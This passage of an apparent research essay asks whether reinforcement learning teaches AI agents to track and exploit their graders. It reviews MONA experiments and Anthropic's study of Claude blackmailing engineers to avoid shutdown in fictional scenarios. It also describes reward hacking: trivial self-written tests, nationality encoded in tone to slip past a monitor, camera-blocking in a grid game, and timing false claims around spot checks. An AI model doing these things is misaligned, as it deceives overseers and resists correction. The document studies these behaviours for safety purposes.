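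*KARL* (2026) reports a larger improvement in an agent trained on knowledge tasks. The trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than its base model's best of sixteen. But sixteen attempts is too few to settle the dispute, because the crossovers Yue and colleagues observed often took more attempts to appear. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem would fail all sixteen attempts 72 percent of the time.

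### Known parts in new combinations

A model might know everything a solution requires without ever having combined that knowledge. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two kinds of model. The first had learned the component skills, and after reinforcement learning it outperformed its original version even when both had hundreds of attempts. The second had learned the combined task directly. Its original version caught up by 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

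Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the arithmetic game Countdown by representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. A pass@k score would not show which combinations a model had learned.

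Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. Qu proposes measuring how often a model produces complete solutions and how well it performs each component separately. If it does well on both, reinforcement learning amplifies those existing abilities. If it has the components but almost never combines them, training can produce new combinations only if some attempts succeed. If it lacks components too, it probably needs more teaching first.

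In experiments with three small models, Qu found that a model could reliably carry out every component of a task and still fail to improve if no complete solution appeared during training. After a modest amount of instruction in combining the components, the models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

The same may be true of strategic knowledge. A model can have learned from pretraining text that departments which underspend lose part of next year's budget, and be able to read its own credit meter, without having connected the two. If reward then teaches it to use up its credits before the administrator sets the next allowance, it has learned a new strategy by combining things it had already learned. Whether reward built a representation or strengthened an existing one depends on whether "representation" means the facts or the plan that combines them.

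Long tasks make it harder to test with pass@k whether reinforcement learning taught a model a new strategy. Suppose an agent needs to make 20 good decisions in a row and makes each correctly half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability on each decision to 95 percent, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. Even a test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly show no successes before training, so the ability would look new although the agent could already make every one of the decisions. Training would need partial credit or easier tasks to produce this improvement, since the agent would hardly ever complete the whole task at first. When a long-task agent does something its base model never did, one should check whether the base model could already make the individual decisions before concluding that reward taught it anything new.

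None of these experiments measured knowledge of budgets or overseers. Their results make it more likely that, where pretraining text already contains the parts of a strategy, reinforcement learning strengthens those parts or combines them in new ways. The results are less informative about a grader's unwritten quirks, because in mathematics and search the model can get all the facts it needs from pretraining text or from the search tool.

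### Adding and removing documents

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic changed the text a model was trained on. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In such a scenario, the model was given emails revealing a plan to replace it and an engineer's affair, and it had to connect the two to attempt blackmail. That takes much of the knowledge in Carlsmith's definition, because the model has to represent what a shutdown would prevent and what would give it power over the person in charge.

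Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, directly or through tasks meant to improve the model's abilities. They now think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

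They tested this by training models on synthetic documents, the method Højmark and colleagues used to change a model's beliefs about its grader. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Others were stories that weren't about blackmail, in which AI systems behaved well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

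A model can behave strategically toward its overseers because of what it learned in pretraining, without any reward for doing so. This seriously weakens such behavior as evidence for premise 4, that training favors tracking whatever raises reward. An observer who saw only the finished model might credit outcome training for behavior that came from pretraining.

The experiment is a limited test of the three hypotheses. It measured how often models misbehaved, and a model could stop blackmailing people while still understanding how blackmail works. The stories may have changed which character the model played more than what it knew. To see whether the effect lasted, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, and the versions that had read the constitution documents kept their advantage. But this training rewarded harmless behavior, so it doesn't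 show what would happen to that advantage over months of training on profit or completed projects.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on chats that contained the same information. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behavior. They suggest that models already tend to learn facts from documents and mostly learn from chats how to use those facts. If they are right, the split between having knowledge and using it begins before outcome training.

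Experiments on reasoning suggest that a model's pretraining data also limits what it can later learn from reward. Qu reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture of pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns the mixture had already established. Qu also cites Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who found that models without habits such as checking their work and backtracking improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in those habits led to much larger gains. Both results are more consistent with reinforcement learning strengthening existing patterns than with it building new ones, though they concern ways of solving problems, not knowledge of graders.

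Removing documents from pretraining would test more directly whether outcome training builds strategic knowledge. One copy of a model would train on text without discussions of AI training, evaluation and oversight. A control copy would train on text with an equal amount of unrelated material removed. After identical outcome training, researchers would test each copy's knowledge of its graders and how closely its behavior followed that knowledge. If the filtered copy caught up with the control, outcome training would have built what was missing from the text. If it stayed behind however long training continued, that would favor the other two hypotheses.

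The filter would have to be very broad, because a model could piece together the idea of a grader from text about school examinations, driving tests, audits or restaurant critics, or from unit tests in code. If a filtered copy still learned about graders, it could have strengthened traces of the idea that the filter missed. To rule this out, researchers would need to give each copy's grader a quirk that the copy could not have learned about from text, such as a preference for reports with an even number of paragraphs.

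### What changed between checkpoints

With a language model, researchers can also compare checkpoints from a single training run. The o3 checkpoints that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied wrote more about possible tests as training went on, but did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked. This is evidence against building, at least for that kind of recognition, and fits the frequency hypothesis best.

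Writing about a grader is only one sign of what a model does with its knowledge. The contrastive-belief experiment by Højmark and colleagues measured behavior instead, and it separates the source of a belief from its effect on that behavior. Because the researchers invented the grader's preferences, o3 could not have learned them in its original pretraining or reinforcement learning. The researchers taught the preferences to early and late checkpoints with the same documents, so any difference in how far the checkpoints followed the belief must come from the training between them.

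In the budget example's terms, the documents set the equivalent of $c$, the quality of the network's estimate. The experiment compares checkpoints on the equivalent of $w_1$, how much the network's choices depend on that estimate. The comparisons that left out the grader make it unlikely that the checkpoints differed because later ones had learned the documents better, which would raise $c$.

Reinforcement learning increased the influence of beliefs about the grader. It may have strengthened their effect or made the model consider them more often. In the promise-breaking test, the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint and by 78 points at the late one. If considering the grader always has the same effect, that effect must be at least 78 points, since the late checkpoint can consider the grader in at most 100% of attempts. The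 early checkpoint must then have considered it in at most about a fifth of attempts, and acted on its belief nearly every time it did. Reminding the early checkpoint about its grader would test this. If the shift then rose to 78 points, frequency would be enough to explain the change.

The experiment replaces o3's knowledge of its real graders with an invented belief, so it can't show whether o3 also built new knowledge about them. A model might learn from thousands of scores that a particular checker ignores comments, and these measurements wouldn't reveal it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 came to represent exploitable environments more distinctly as training went on, which suggests that representations can change too. The finding doesn't show whether the change added information or amplified a distinction that was already there.

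### Could feedback create awareness from nothing?

In an online discussion of how an AI takeover might happen, a commenter argued that it couldn't, at least with current methods. If a model had no situational awareness before developers trained it on human feedback, the commenter wouldn't expect the feedback to produce any. The commenter gave the example of a model that builds websites. Its pages display badly on large screens, but its raters all have ordinary screens and approve of the pages, so the model learns to repeat the error. Because the reward is the same whether the raters missed the error or liked the pages that way, the model has no reason to distinguish the two cases. Plotting against overseers requires that distinction, and the commenter thought developers would have to do a lot of extra work to give a system the necessary foresight.

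This argument works for that example, where knowing why the raters approved doesn't increase the reward, but it fails if the raters differ. Suppose half of them have large screens, on which the error is visible. An elaborate page with the error gets approval from 80 percent of raters with ordinary screens and 20 percent of those with large ones, while a plain page gets 60 percent from both groups. An agent that always builds the elaborate page gets 50 percent approval overall, and one that always builds the plain page gets 60 percent. An agent that can tell which screen a rater has gets 70 percent by building the elaborate page only for raters who won't see the error. Feedback then rewards tracking what the rater can't see, although a fixed rule about screen size would be enough.

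The scenario's author replied that situational awareness becomes more likely as people push AI systems toward more ambitious tasks, because it helps with those tasks, and that it could arise through reinforcement learning. He argued that if today's methods can't produce it, they probably can't produce as much value as possible either, and developers will move on to methods that can. He also doubted that systems will have only the abilities each job requires, since one chatbot already serves as programmer, therapist and storyteller. The commenter partly agreed, and would consider situational awareness significantly more likely in a system that could do advanced research in several fields.

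The reply about usefulness repeats premise 4 more than it supports it, since awareness can be useful even if a given training method can't produce it. But the commenter's claim is about a model that starts with no situational awareness, and current language models start with some. Their pretraining data includes text about raters and what they overlook, so the models can start acting on that knowledge without feedback having to create it.

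## Rewarding steps instead of results

If rewarding results pushes agents to track whatever those results depend on, rewarding something else should change what they track. The usual alternative is to reward individual steps. For example, if an experienced buyer scores each of the shop agent's purchase orders before the stock arrives, the agent gains from knowing how that buyer judges orders.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines outcome and process rewards for a reasoning model roughly as

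$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer correct}\},\qquad R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,z_{1:t})$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $x$ is the task, and $z_{1:t}$ is everything the model has written up to step $t$. The formula for $R_{\text{proc}}$ leaves two choices open. The step score $r_t$ can reflect how good the step looks, or how well attempts turn out after steps like it. The training algorithm can credit an action with its own score alone, or with all later scores as well.

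### From mathematics to agents

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that feedback on final answers was enough to get correct answers and needed fewer labels, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained models to score mathematical solutions, using up to 200 solutions per problem. Models trained on labels for each step did significantly better than models trained on one label per solution, at every amount of data.

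*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scoring only final answers still dominated in 2025, although researchers were also using models that score individual steps in mathematics, coding, robotics and agents. Step labels are expensive, and for agents it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an action's value has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Several methods reviewed in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) score a step by the predicted chance of success from that point.

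Step scores based on the chance of success still depend on the final result. Suppose that chance goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.4, and then the attempt succeeds. If each step's score is the change in that chance, the scores are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. They add up to 0.5, which is the final result minus the starting chance, so the best policy is the same as under an outcome reward, as with StoreBench's scores for each working period. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends this guarantee to process reward models in general, but the guarantee holds only for scores built this way. For example, a judge who gives a point for every step that looks valid could reward unnecessary steps.

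Other methods, such as *VeriGate* (2026), keep the outcome reward and add step scores to it. These mostly help an agent learn faster from results, so training still favors tracking whatever raises reward (premise 4).

Rewarding only results can also train a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong. The model labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is right, and it earns reward only for that prediction. It outperformed every other trained step judge in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that checking steps helps the model predict the result, so the reward also strengthens the checking.

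### How MONA works

To remove the pressure, a designer has to change both what the step scores depend on and how far back credit flows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do both. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Training goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the task. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment.
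2. The algorithm cuts the attempt into separate episodes of one step each.
3. Each step earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is a judge's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The judge must not base this score on what the step actually led to.
4. The algorithm updates the policy as usual, crediting each step with its own score and nothing later.

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a$ that maximizes

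$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

whereas MONA favors the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces each move in a plan only if the move pays off at once or looks promising to the judge.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams from *Agent Incentives* to prove that an agent choosing an action under MONA can gain only by controlling the action's immediate effect and the scores for that step, whereas under ordinary training it can gain by controlling any later state or reward.

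### A step that costs 0.1 now

Suppose an agent is writing a report and can first look up the reviewer's past verdicts. The search lowers its immediate reward by 0.1 but raises the chance of a favorable final verdict, worth 1, from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent then averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it searches, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't.

| Training rule | Judge's score for searching, compared with skipping | Total gain from searching | Effect of training |
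|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict, credited to every step | no judge | +0.2 | more searching |
| Final verdict and step scores, credited to every earlier step | −0.1 | +0.1 | more searching |
| MONA | 0 | −0.1 | less searching |
| MONA | +0.3 | +0.2 | more searching |

Adding a disapproving judge to ordinary training stops the search only if the judge deducts more than 0.2. Under MONA, the later verdict no longer counts toward the decision to search, so training discourages the search even if the judge is indifferent. But if the judge awards the search more than 0.1, training reinforces it again. A judge who correctly foresees the 0.3 improvement and scores the search accordingly creates the same incentive as the final verdict.

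Likewise, training reinforces asking an administrator for more credits or a supplier for a larger credit line only when the judge thinks the request is worth making.

MONA stops rewarding the agent for finding the reviewer's past verdicts, but it can reward the agent for using them. The final verdict still determines the reward for the last step, so if the past verdicts are already in the agent's prompt, training rewards writing the report to suit them.

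### What changed in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In both, the comparison model received the same rewards, but its training credited later rewards to earlier steps. Any difference in behavior therefore comes from how training assigns credit.

In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it had never seen. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because Gemini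 was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the other task, the model summarized a loan application, then decided whether to accept it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

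The MONA model reached roughly that score. The model with ordinary training exceeded it by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which were more doubtful about English applicants than about otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. Neither model triggered the monitor to any significant degree.

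In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone, which suggests that it was not learning to evade its overseer. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training rewarded passing information to a later step, but it gives little evidence that the model tracked the monitor.

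The longest task was a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training produced camera-blocking 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent, while MONA with a perfect judge produced them 0.0 and 99.9 percent of the time. Heath took these figures from the original release's published data, so they aren't an independent replication.

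Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA worked just by keeping the agent from ever trying the exploit. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop.

Another variant of the loan task based approval on a result. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary was scored by how good that decision was. The summarizing model soon learned to influence the copy through tone. Its own training still covered only one step, but this didn't help because the step's score included the later outcome.

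These results support premise 4 for plans that take several steps. With the rewards held fixed, a model learned to set up its own later success only when training credited that success to the earlier step. However, the language-model tasks had just two steps, and the researchers designed every environment to make the exploits easy to observe. They also measured the models' behavior, which is only indirect evidence of what the models represented.

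### A judge at every step

The main objection to relying on step rewards is that the agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its approval score, for example by making a human judge think that an action will turn out well. They also say MONA can't fix flattery, because a flattering reply can earn its reward in a single step.

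Step rewards may even make a judge's preferences easier for an agent to learn. In the budget example, it took about 40,000 episodes to detect an effect of one percentage point. Suppose instead that a judge scores each step separately, that a certain phrase adds 0.01 to the score, and that other influences make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent starts out using the phrase in half of its steps, the effect is detectable after about 1,600 scored steps, or 27 episodes of 60 steps each.

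MONA should therefore put less pressure on a model to represent how an early action will affect a distant verdict, and probably more on it to represent how the judge will react now. Richens and colleagues' second theorem suggests that an agent with only immediate goals may need less of a world model, but predicting a judge who thinks ahead could require knowing much of what that judge knows. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with MONA and one with outcome rewards, and measuring how much each changes its behavior in response to new information about its judge and about its final grader.

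A model trained with MONA can also keep strategic habits it learned elsewhere, such as from pretraining text, if each step looks acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues claim that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen.

### Better, more varied and less predictable graders

Cotra anticipated this problem in 2022, writing that better feedback and similar fixes would "change the nature of the game" that her hypothetical model plays, but would not end it. She considers several kinds of improved grading in the *Appendices* to her essay. Her argument is easier to assess if we ask how much the agent gains, under each kind, from knowing who is grading it.

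An agent that writes policy briefs might score 0.8 for a brief slanted toward the grader's politics, 0.4 for one slanted the other way, and 0.65 from any grader for a neutral one. If all the graders share the same politics, the agent does best by always slanting its briefs their way, without knowing anything about a particular grader. If half the graders are on each side and the agent can't tell them apart, either slant averages 0.6, so the neutral brief scores best, as supporters of varied graders hope.

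The neutral brief is no longer the agent's best choice once it has a clue that identifies the grader's side more than 62.5 percent of the time. With a perfect clue, the agent scores 0.8 by matching every grader. Varying the graders then rewards the agent for modeling each one instead of for a fixed habit.

Cotra grants that varied biases would partly cancel out, but she expects a capable model to find clues to the grader's knowledge and politics. She adds that almost everyone is susceptible to some tactics, such as flattery, so those biases wouldn't cancel. Variety might even make things worse, because simple rules fail more often when situations differ, which favors a model that works out how to earn reward in each one.

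Williams and colleagues' experiment supports her point about clues, because their model learned to treat gameable users differently even when all users' opening messages were identical. But there were only two types of user, which made the distinction fairly easy to learn.

More careful graders leave an agent fewer errors to exploit. Cotra imagines the model answering questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while better-informed people score its honesty. The model would do best by telling the truth about the Earth. After many such lessons, it might behave as though the best-informed graders available were always watching. That would be a large improvement in ordinary use, but it wouldn't help with false claims that no available grader can detect.

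When code checks the agent's work, designers can block known exploits, as Raghuvanshi and colleagues did in their store. Screening is less reliable for conversation. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the agent responded to screening by talking users out of booking instead of lying to them, which fits Cotra's description almost literally.

Checking only some reports deters false claims only if the agent can't predict which reports will be checked. Suppose a false claim gains 0.2 when nobody checks it and loses 0.6 when someone does, and graders check 40 percent of reports. An agent that can't predict the checks loses an average of 0.12 per report by making the claim, so it does better by being honest. An agent that predicts them perfectly can make the claim only when nobody will check, and gains an average of 0.12 per report. Cotra expects staged temptations to deter some misconduct,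 since the model will sometimes guess wrong, but they also reward learning to recognize them. Safety training doesn't reliably remove that kind of reasoning, since o3's metagaming on one evaluation more than doubled over a final stretch of training that included safety training.

Cotra's claim therefore holds up best when graders leave clues that the agent can use. When there are no clues, changing the graders can remove the agent's reward for tracking them. Hiding every clue is hard over a long task, because the grader's instructions, questions and earlier scores all reveal something about the grader.

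### What the agent can no longer learn

A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, since MONA doesn't maximize total reward. Whether this is a real loss depends on the task. In the programming task, the extra reward came from worthless tests, so giving it up improved the code. In the loan task, the MONA model gave up accuracy that the designers had decided it shouldn't have.

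MONA can miss a good strategy that looks bad to the judge. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained on approval would have had little chance of learning it. In the shop, an agent trained on profit could discover that an ugly, overpriced shirt sells out every spring. A MONA agent would learn to stock it only if the judge already expected it to sell, or if the agent could convincingly explain why it would.

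In theory, how well a MONA agent performs depends on the quality of the judge's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary training could find. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from each new position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume that training finds the best action for each step, and real judges make mistakes. When the researchers added random errors to the judge's estimates in Camera Dropbox, the agent performed less consistently if trained to look only one step ahead. Training it to look several steps ahead restored good performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera-blocking.

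A designer can also give the judge more help. The most cautious judge approves an action only if it would help the judge finish the task personally. A less restrictive judge predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. A judge could also consult a prediction market, but in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score and lead the judge to approve the trick. If the judge waits for the real result, MONA becomes the same as ordinary training. A company that kept retraining its judge on which approved orders had made money would move partway toward ordinary training.

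Heath tried replacing the perfect judge in Camera Dropbox with simple models that had learned to predict intended behavior and hacking. With the best of these, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time. We can infer little from this about how much worse imperfect judges perform, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

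Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, and advised developers to first monitor more closely for reward hacking. They would use MONA where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since the behaviors that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.
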